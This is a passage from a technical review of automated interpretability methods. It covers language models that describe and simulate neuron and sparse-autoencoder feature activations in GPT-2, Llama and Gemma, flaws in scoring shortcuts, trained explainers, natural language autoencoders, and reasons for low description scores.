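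Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the runs. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive texts. If those positions were completely random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The number of marks also helps distinguish inactive from activating texts, and it does not depend on the guess. Inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts 1.9, and a rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

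The problem persists in newer versions. In 27 later runs on features of Gemma 2 2B, the excerpts were no longer centred and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but counting the marks still scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in inactive texts, so answering "yes" unless that position is marked scores 0.978.

It is uncertain whether the judges used these clues. In a smaller sample of 50 features, each of three judges had 16 items in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and got 14 or 15 of them right. This suggests that they did not rely on position, but 16 items are very few. The judges were somewhat more accurate on features for which the number of marks was a better clue, so they may have used that number.

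### Evidence that the description still matters

The scores still depend on the descriptions despite the shortcuts. Shuffling the descriptions while keeping the texts in the same order cut Jev's average on the 400 neurons from 0.197 to 0.017.

Chen also removed the position clue in a test of 49 of the SAE features, using 64-token excerpts in which the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. The best rule that always predicts the same position scored 0.015. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from differences within texts.

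Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts. The position clue explains only part of the drop, since the new excerpts were also longer and more of them were random. Even so, scores from the two kinds of excerpt are not comparable.

The test did not show that the clue changed the ranking of the features. If the clue had distorted the ranking, Jev's scores on the centred excerpts should have correlated more strongly with the scores of the middle-token prediction than with Jev's own scores on the new excerpts. Instead, the rank correlation was 0.51 with the middle-token prediction and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the new excerpts. However, the test covered one simulator and 49 features. On artificial rankings, it detected distortion only when the clue had a weight of about 0.6 or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

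Models trained on such data may be at greater risk of scoring well without using the description. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's excerpts activate a feature. The model trained with descriptions scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without them scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the new excerpts, the score of the version with descriptions fell to 0.193.

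### Similar scores for trained and random transformers

A description can also score well without showing that the subject model learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
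- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the original token vectors kept
- a control, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features per SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

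Many features in the random versions respond to a single word. One from an untrained model activated on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. A random network can support such a feature because each token always enters it as the same vector. The control removes this consistency, which explains why it scored so badly.

The trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those of the random versions kept responding to only one or a few. In the random versions, features that responded to more tokens tended to score lower. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still scored well.

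The score is accurate for the "papers" feature, since a description that names the word does predict when the feature activates. But the score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model does anything interesting with it. SAEs may still find more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show it.

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, however, randomising the SAE instead of the model gave median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, only slightly above the 0.51 for random descriptions. This suggests that the search for suitable directions matters. Single neurons in a random transformer might therefore score much lower than SAE features do, but Heap and colleagues did not test them.

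### What a sound test set needs

The test texts must be separate from those used to write the description, but the two sets can easily overlap by mistake. When Chen built a test set with EleutherAI's current software, 10 of the 50 activating test texts for each feature had also been used to write its description, because both selections started from the same random seed.

Excerpts should start at random points, so that the strongest activation can be anywhere in the excerpt. The activations also need to come from the same set-up as the originals. When Chen recomputed Neuronpedia's activations, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the special token that marks the start of a text and 0.08 without it.

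For fuzzing, the marks in inactive texts should follow the same pattern as those in activating texts. One way to do this is to copy the mark positions from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Any rule based only on the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build such a test.

The test also needs inactive texts that seem to fit the description, and a cheap search could find candidates. Paulo and colleagues compared the vector of a description with the vectors of texts for about $50 per 100,000 features. The resulting scores agreed poorly with human ratings, but the method might work well enough for choosing difficult texts. Estimating precision would also require a separate random sample, or weights that correct for the selection.

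A better metric does not make up for having too few texts. Van der Ben and colleagues also tested purity, which uses average precision to measure how well high activations distinguish texts that fit the description from texts that don't. Average precision is designed for rare concepts, but purity's intraclass correlation across draws of examples was still about 0.

Each score should appear next to the scores of a shuffled description and the best rule that ignores the description, on the same texts. A comparison with a random version of the subject model is also useful for supporting a claim that the model learned what the description names, but it is less important if the goal is only to know what activates a neuron.

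## Training models to describe and simulate neurons

OpenAI used GPT-4 without training it to describe or simulate neurons. In October 2024, Transluce trained smaller models for both tasks and described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron has one description for its most positive activations and one for its most negative, for a total of 917,504.

### Many candidates for each neuron

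Choi and colleagues gave the explainer 10 to 20 exemplars as plain text, with double braces around the most strongly activating tokens. The prompt also contained one worked example from OpenAI's neuron puzzles.

The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. It wrote many candidate descriptions, each from a prompt that differed slightly in the number and choice of exemplars and in the worked example. A simulator then scored the candidates on new texts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

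Neuron 8883 in layer 31 illustrates why it helps. Its exemplars have no common topic. They include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian passage about black holes. These are five of the candidates, slightly shortened:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
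| Specific capitalised letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |

The third candidate fits because the exemplars contain "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов", which has the same fragment in Cyrillic. The first and fourth describe the type of document, and the last seems to come from treating "stab" as a clue about meaning. Picking one of the five at random would give an average score of 0.25.

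Across 2,000 neurons, the average score of the best candidate followed a power law with a ceiling:

average best score = c − b × k^(−a)

Here c is the ceiling, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If c were 0.6, b 0.2 and a 0.5, the average would be 0.40 with one candidate, 0.50 with four and 0.55 with 16, so each fourfold increase in candidates would halve the distance to the ceiling. The curve fitted to scores for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

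Giving the explainer more worked examples lowered the scores, and so did asking it to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidate descriptions less varied. That can't be the whole reason, since extra examples also lowered the score when there was only one candidate.

### Training the simulator and the explainer

The simulator had to score about 23 million candidates, 25 per description, which would have been too slow with a large prompted model. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it further on this one task. The fine-tuned simulator takes a description and a plain text, and predicts an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token instead of the next word.

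Ideally, it would learn from accurate descriptions paired with true activations. But finding accurate descriptions automatically requires a simulator, so the researchers trained it in two stages:

1. A first simulator learned from about 2,100 neurons. The training data paired their activations with randomly chosen candidates, whether good or bad.
2. The first simulator ranked the candidates for 2,000 other neurons. A second simulator learned from the highest-scoring ones and did the scoring from then on.

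The researchers also used the best candidates to improve the explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each description of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it to produce the best one directly. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned explainer reached a score that the original would have needed about 150 to reach. It then wrote 25 candidates for every description in the database. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, scored slightly higher.

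Writing the candidate descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, for a combined cost of about $0.046 per neuron. At the prices given earlier, using GPT-4 to write one description of each neuron in the smaller GPT-2 XL, without scoring, would have cost about the same in total.

### Comparison with a human expert

A human expert described 100 random neurons from the same exemplars. This was one of the study's authors, chosen from four annotators for consistently high scores. For each neuron, the researchers took the expert's best description and the explainer's best, and scored both on texts that had played no part in the selection:

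| Simulator | Explainer | Human expert | Neurons on which the explainer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron. The expert could revise a description after seeing its score, but made only three attempts on average, so the explainer's lead may come partly from having more attempts.

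A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate description. For one neuron, both descriptions named terms related to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward, and differed mainly in their examples. The explainer's description scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, a larger gap than the explainer's average lead of 0.06. The comparison is evidence that the automated descriptions are about as good as a careful person's by this measure, but not that people would find them better.

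### Why the scores are not comparable with GPT-2's

In most layers of Llama, the most common scores are around 0.5 or higher, while those in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 are mostly close to 0. The studies used different subject models and different simulators, so this gap doesn't show that Llama's neurons are easier to describe or that the descriptions are that much better. Changing the simulator alone can raise the average score from 0.38 to 0.61, as the table above shows.

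Transluce also used a different mix of test texts, with 20 top-activating and five random texts, while OpenAI used five of each. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts the single activation in each top-activating text and wrongly predicts one of the same strength in each random text. If each text has 64 tokens, the same description with the same faults would score 0.70 on OpenAI's mix and 0.89 on Transluce's.

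Choi and colleagues also tried OpenAI's prompt format, with an activation after every token. It scored lower than their own format but still above OpenAI's published average of 0.151, so at least some of the difference comes from the set-up.

### Links that people cannot follow

A fine-tuned simulator can learn to predict activations that the description doesn't imply, because it is trained to match the neuron's true activations even when the description is wrong. Suppose the explainer often writes "specific technical terms" for neurons that activate on capital letters. After training on enough of these examples, the simulator may predict high activations on capital letters whenever a description contains that phrase. The description would then score well, even though a person who read it would look for technical terms.

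The first training stage makes private associations more likely because it includes many bad descriptions. The second stage uses better descriptions, but the first simulator is used to choose them. The explainer then learns from the descriptions that score best with the second simulator, so any private association can spread from one model to the other.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge the risk. The prompted simulator had not been trained on such pairs and still scored the explainer's descriptions higher than the expert's, so learned associations can't account for the explainer's entire lead. But those associations could still have determined which of the 25 candidates was chosen for a particular neuron. As a remedy, the researchers suggest training the simulator on the activations that people would predict from each description.

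### Describing features from their vectors

Transluce's explainers still need exemplars, but since 2025 several groups have trained models to describe a unit from a vector alone, without any text that activates it. Most of this work concerns SAE features of the vectors that pass between a model's layers.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer model to output existing Neuronpedia descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B features. They inserted each feature's vector into a prompt in place of a word, as in "What does … mean at layer 9?"

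They tested it on 1,550 features left out of the training. A language model judged how closely each new description matched the existing one, from 0 to 1, and a fine-tuned simulator like Transluce's provided simulation scores. They also tried whole activation vectors, which represent everything the model has encoded at one token and are much less like the training data:

| Source of the description | Match with existing description | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole vectors |
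|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Existing description | 1.00 | 0.43 | – |

The trained explainer did clearly better than copying the description of the most similar feature, so it had learned to do more than look up descriptions. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains itself better than other models can. However, the earlier Llama-3-8B did just as well, and its activation vectors are nearly identical to those of Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity of the explainer's vectors therefore seems to matter, rather than whether it is the same model.

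Some apparent errors came from the existing descriptions. Of 100 outputs that the judge rated 0, just over a quarter were clear mistakes by the explainer, while in more than 40% the existing description was wrong or ambiguous. One feature activated on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as a feature for technical terms about computation, but the trained explainer correctly described it as a feature for phrases that express a contrast.

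In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Google's Gemma 3 models, but added the feature's vector at the layer it came from and trained only the later layers. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52% of features in a broad sample, compared with 1.6% before training. Training on 1,500 examples was enough to reach 36%. Agreement was much lower for small models and late layers, falling to 4% in the worst case. The researchers kept only features with fairly clear and well-supported descriptions, so agreement on all features would probably be lower.

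Running these explainers takes little compute because they can describe a new feature without a search through a probe dataset. But they were trained on descriptions that other models wrote from exemplars, and may reproduce the faults in those descriptions.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe whole activation vectors and don't need existing descriptions of units as a target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the subject model together. A verbalizer turns a vector into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Both first learn from summaries of texts, because without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense. Further training then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor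 can recover the original vector. The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the vectors)

A reconstructor that always returned the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders start at 0.3 to 0.4 and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor's role is similar to a simulator's, and it could likewise develop a private code with the model that writes the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. The same test would suit a fine-tuned neuron simulator.

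They also edited descriptions and measured the effect on the subject model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

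The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each activation requires about 500 tokens of output.

In May 2026, Neuronpedia made two of these autoencoders available, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried giving the verbalizer SAE features instead of whole activations. Some of the descriptions were passable, but they stress that the trial was unscientific and that they don't know why it sometimes works. They also used the reconstructor to turn existing feature descriptions into vectors, but these almost never resembled the features' own vectors.

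### What this offers for single neurons

None of these vector-based explainers has yet been shown to work on single neurons. In early experiments, Li and colleagues found that their explainer struggled with vectors from other parts of the network. They suspect that the vector has to come from the same kind of place they insert it into.

A neuron's output weights lie in the same space as SAE features, but they determine what the neuron adds to the model's computation, not what activates it. In Llama, the activation depends on two separate lists of input weights, and a single vector can't represent both.

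Polysemantic neurons pose a further problem. When Meng and colleagues inserted two features at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, the output was "love of coffee". If a neuron responded to love in some texts and coffee in others, a merged description like this would be misleading.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that avoids such merging by splitting a neuron's weights before describing them. ROTATE compares a weight vector with every token in the model's vocabulary. If the vector represents one concept, a few tokens should get extreme values and the rest stay near the average. ROTATE searches near the neuron's weights for vectors with this pattern, and each new search excludes the tokens already found. A language model describes each resulting vector from its top tokens and activating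 texts, and another combines up to 50 of these descriptions into a single description of the neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions of 150 Llama neurons with Transluce's. A language model received a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. ROTATE won in nearly all the settings, with its largest lead on moderately activating texts (ranks 100 to 500), where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. This fits the concern that top exemplars leave out much of what a neuron responds to. But the test included only activating texts, so it favored descriptions that listed many things and did not penalize false alarms. The moderately activating texts also came from the Pile, which ROTATE's descriptions drew on, while Transluce had used other web text and chats.

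## Why most neurons get low scores

Choi and colleagues cite an average score of 0.151 for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. At that score, the simulated activations explain only about 2% of the variance in the true ones. A score this low could be due to the neuron, the description, the simulator or the scoring method.

### Scores by layer and model size

A small minority of neurons did much better, with about 1.5% scoring above 0.72 and about 0.3% (just over 1,000) reaching 0.8. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also points to a small group of neurons that are easy to describe. It compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and that those neurons usually had clear interpretations. The similar proportions could be a coincidence.

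Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply as the subject model grew. OpenAI thought larger models might score lower because later layers may be harder to describe.

The effect of depth varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, with each of three explainers. In some layers (14 to 18, 30 and 31), the distribution of scores has two peaks. The same explainer and simulator were used for all the neurons, so the peaks suggest that some neurons really are easier to describe than others. They could also reflect kinds of text that the simulator handles well or badly.

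### What the token alone predicts

A simple baseline shows how much a neuron's activation depends on the current token, regardless of context. OpenAI calculated each neuron's average activation on each token and used these averages as predictions. It also had GPT-4 write descriptions from the tokens with the highest averages.

On the texts used to build it, the table correlates with the activations at least as well as any other prediction based only on the current token. Its score there is

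table's score = √(variance between tokens ÷ total variance)

where the variance between tokens is the part that remains if every activation is replaced by its token's average. Take the earlier example of a neuron that activates only on a negated "stop", which is one "stop" in ten. The table predicts a tenth of the full activation for every "stop" and scores 0.32 on ordinary text. The description "the word 'stop'" also scores 0.32, while one that mentions the negation could score 1.

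A description that scores higher than the table must therefore capture something about the context. According to the contributions list in OpenAI's paper, Dan Mossing used such comparisons to find less trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes.

A description that scores lower than the table may still be a good summary. The table has about 50,000 entries, so it can cover a neuron that responds to 40 unrelated words, which a one-sentence description can't do.

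### Several meanings in one neuron

The most common explanation for low scores is that many neurons are polysemantic. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons in Llama that also activated on texts unrelated to the Bible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, reports a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features.

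If this is why scores are low, units that respond to one thing should score higher with the same explainer and simulator. OpenAI looked for such units among the directions in a layer. The search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 describes the direction from its exemplars, then simulates its activations from the description.
2. The researchers keep the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction's weights to increase the correlation between the true and simulated activations.

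In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

A direction can be easier to describe than a neuron. Suppose one neuron responds equally to "stop" and "red", and another responds only to "red". On a text made up of "stop", "red", "coffee" and "the", the description "the word 'stop'" scores 0.58 for the first neuron. It scores 1 for the direction formed by subtracting the second neuron from the first, because their responses to "red" cancel out.

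However, the 0.718 score is inflated because the search optimises it directly. Normally, the explainer fits a description to a given unit, but here the second step also fits the unit to the description. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and therefore 6,400 adjustable weights, while ten texts of 64 tokens provide only 640 activations to match. With so many weights, some direction could match almost any predictions on those texts, even those from a poor description.

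Testing on new texts would guard against this, but the search would still favour directions that GPT-4 can easily describe and simulate. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The result supports the idea that a layer contains directions that are easier to describe than most of its neurons, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much polysemanticity lowers the neurons' scores.

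### Neurons compared with SAE features

SAEs offer a better test, because their training doesn't use descriptions or scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with several alternatives, using 150 units of each kind. In early layers, the features scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4, they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals. In the last layer, they scored barely higher than the alternatives.

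This comparison used the vectors that pass between layers, whose dimensions are not feed-forward neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 features with 100 feed-forward neurons, using the simulation procedure from Anthropic's earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and simulator. The features scored significantly higher on average, and in a separate test their activations were also more specific.

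Paulo and colleagues also report that neurons usually lack a simple interpretation and that SAE features can be easier to interpret. SAE features scored higher in the detection tests described earlier too, but those tests counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the most active neurons there. This may have left out much of what some neurons respond to.

The advantage of SAE features doesn't prove that they correspond to concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left parts of some SAEs untrained and scored descriptions of 200 features from each. These descriptions scored nearly as well as those for fully trained SAEs. Features may therefore be easy to describe partly because so few are active at once.

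Averages can also make SAEs look more interpretable than they are, because they count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate each other. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

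### Changing the model instead of the unit

Another way to test the explanation is to train the subject model differently. OpenAI found that scores rose when it trained models with other activation functions, the non-linear functions that turn a neuron's weighted input into its activation. One of its researchers had suggested a sparse function, which would leave fewer neurons active at once.

This is good evidence that the neurons themselves affect the score, but it doesn't show that the new neurons had fewer meanings. A different activation function also changes how often and how strongly neurons activate, which can change the score even if the meanings stay the same.

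*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports on models with most of their weights forced to zero, a more drastic change that left each neuron with only a few connections. In the parts of the models that performed simple, hand-made tasks, the neurons often corresponded to natural concepts. But sparser weights also made the models less capable, so the method may be hard to apply to models people want to use.

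### PRISM: several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, it should help to give it several descriptions. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. They rank texts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation and sample 1,000 texts evenly from the top 1%.
2. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups of similar texts.
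3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the explainer, receives the 20 most strongly activating texts from each group, with the activating tokens in brackets, and writes one description per group.

To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the AUC, as in CoSy. It measures how often one of these texts activates the neuron more strongly than one of 1,000 control texts does. The table shows the averages for about 60 units per model. The single descriptions come from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and, for the other models, from a method that also considers a unit's effect on the model's output.

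| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column favours PRISM because it counts the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of five still reached 0.65. The real descriptions do contain information, since the best of five reached 0.85, but on average they scored no higher than OpenAI's single description.

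This is weak evidence that the neurons have five meanings each. If they did, and PRISM had found them, all five descriptions should score well. The AUC also doesn't measure whether several descriptions together cover more of what activates the neuron, which is their main potential benefit.

PRISM's clustering can make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. The vectors represent whole texts, so a neuron that responds to the word "to" could get one group about finance, another about sport and a third about cooking. PRISM also makes five groups for every neuron, however many patterns there are. For one neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, PRISM's descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. These may be separate meanings, or just topics of texts in which the neuron is active.

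PRISM measures polysemanticity by how similar the five descriptions are to each other. For Llama, they were often nearly as different as descriptions drawn at random. That could mean Llama's neurons are highly polysemantic, but with an average AUC of 0.52, it could equally mean many of the descriptions are wrong.

In a small human check, one co-author labelled the five groups for each of six units and rated how varied they were. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's measure. This suggests that a person and Gemini find similar variety in the same texts, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to each theme separately.

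Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons were easier to interpret than SAE features, the opposite of the earlier results. But the neurons and features came from different models, and only the two GPT-2 models belong to the same family. The published formula for the AUC also gives no credit for ties, which lowers the scores of units that are often inactive. A feature that is active in five of the ten generated texts and in none of the control texts scores 0.5, but would score 0.75 with the usual half credit for ties.

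### A defence of neurons as units

Neurons can be useful units of analysis even if many of them are hard to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. One task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the circuit's activations, replaced all others with their averages, and measured

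faithfulness = (circuit's result − baseline) ÷ (full model's result − baseline)

The result is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one, and the baseline is the result when every unit is set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and a circuit of SAE features needed roughly the same number of units. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the output of the feed-forward layer, where each dimension mixes contributions from all the neurons. Circuits made from those dimensions were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating how much each unit contributes.

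They then used Transluce's descriptions to study how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron's description was 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Changing this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

These results show that a description can be informative about a neuron's role in a particular task, but not that most neurons have a single meaning. A neuron that helps determine a verb form may do something unrelated in other texts. The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out just 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

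Arora and colleagues suggest that newer model designs may favour sparse activations. Each GPT-2 neuron has one list of input weights, while each Llama neuron has two, and the second list may let a layer store more concepts without making more neurons active. This hypothesis could partly explain why Llama's neurons score higher than GPT-2's, but the two sets of scores also come from different tests.

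### Behaviour that does not fit a short phrase

A neuron with a single function could still be hard to describe. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for, or behave in ways too complex to summarise briefly.

Some evidence suggests that short phrases leave out part of a neuron's behaviour. In vision networks, weighted sums of up to ten concepts predicted activations better than single phrases did, although they still explained only a small part of the variance. The token table could provide a similar test for language models. If the table scored much higher than a correct short description, the neuron's behaviour would be predictable but too varied for the phrase to capture.

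Unfamiliar concepts are much harder to demonstrate. A neuron that represents an unfamiliar concept would activate on texts with no theme that people recognise, and so would a polysemantic neuron with many meanings. OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to understand, but people had evidently recognised something in them, so these neurons are better evidence of a weak explainer than of concepts beyond human understanding.

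*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes judging how interpretable a unit is without generating a description. This would help separate units with no recognisable pattern from units whose pattern the explainer described badly. It would not show whether an unrecognisable pattern is a concept.

### How much is due to the explainer and simulator

Better descriptions raise scores. In OpenAI's study, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and Transluce's five candidate descriptions of one Llama neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. A neuron that is easy to describe can therefore get a low score if the explainer makes only one attempt.

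On average, though, the explainer has made less difference than that example suggests. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, the scores of the human expert and the automated explainer differed by only 0.04 with the prompted simulator and 0.06 with the fine-tuned one. Their scores also correlated across neurons, so both tended to do badly on the same ones. But they worked from the same exemplars, and poor ones could have misled both.

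The simulator made a much bigger difference:

| Source of the descriptions | Prompted simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | Share of the gap to 1 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated explainer | 0.38 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Human expert | 0.34 | 0.55 | 32% |

The fine-tuned simulator closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score on the same neurons, descriptions and test texts. Measurement error could account for more than a third of the gap, since a better simulator could close more of it. It could also account for less, since the fine-tuned simulator may have learned associations that a human reader wouldn't make, and gains from those associations don't reflect what the descriptions say.

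This estimate does not apply to GPT-2 XL. When Chen replaced GPT-4 with Jev as the simulator for 400 of its neurons, the average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197, which closed only 4% of the gap. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task, so a trained simulator might do better, but it would have to be far better than Jev for measurement error to explain most of GPT-2 XL's low scores.

Feldhus and Kopf point to another source of error, the conversion of activations to a scale from 0 to 10. Rounding loses little information when activations are spread evenly over the whole scale, as the rounded values still have a correlation of 0.995 with the originals. It loses more for a neuron whose activations are mostly below a tenth of its maximum, because these all become 0.

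### Rare activations and the score itself

Neurons activate strongly so rarely that a small sample of random text often contains no strong activations for even a perfect description to predict. This explains why scores on random texts are so low, but not why the average for GPT-2 XL is only about 0.15. Chen's similar average of 0.160 comes from top-and-random scoring, in which half the texts are those that activate the neuron most strongly. The simulator therefore had strong activations to predict, and usually predicted them poorly.

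The way the score pools tokens limits how high some descriptions can score. On Chen's 400 neurons, descriptions that identify the topic of the activating texts but not the tokens that activate the neuron can average at most 0.288. A description with a low score may therefore still be right about the topic, though this isn't a flaw in the score if the aim is to predict individual activations.

### Which causes have the best support

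The simulator's effect has the clearest support, because the experiments changed only the simulator. The explainer's effect is also well established, but for Llama the difference between a careful person and the automated explainer was small. Small random samples lower scores, but they can't be the main cause when half the texts are top-activating.

Strong evidence shows that many neurons respond in unrelated contexts and that SAE features usually get better descriptions. Polysemanticity is plausibly the largest single cause of GPT-2 XL's low scores, but no experiment has measured its share. The comparison with SAE features doesn't isolate it, because they differ from neurons in how often they activate as well as in how many meanings they have. The direction search doesn't isolate it either, because it optimised the score it reported. A more direct test would give each neuron several descriptions,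 check each one separately, and measure how much the simulation score rises when the simulator receives them all.

Some neurons may score low because they represent concepts unknown to people, but this remains speculative. Complex behaviour is a more plausible explanation, since short phrases clearly omit some of what neurons respond to. It is hard to distinguish from polysemanticity, however, because a long list of conditions could describe one complicated function or many simple ones.

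## Precision, recall and causal effect of the descriptions

The description "days of the week" could mean that the neuron activates on days of the week and on nothing else. It could also mean that the model uses the neuron to represent days of the week, so changing its activation should change how the model handles them. A high simulation score is weak evidence for the first claim and no evidence for the second. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons against both claims.

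### Precision and recall of the best-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they built two sets of test sentences:

1. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. If the neuron stays inactive on the word, the description has raised a false alarm.
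2. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fits the description. An activating word that doesn't fit is a miss.

GPT-3.5 made mistakes with spelling, so a program checked the descriptions that concern the form of words. The researchers found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed incorrect and ambiguous ones. They then calculated

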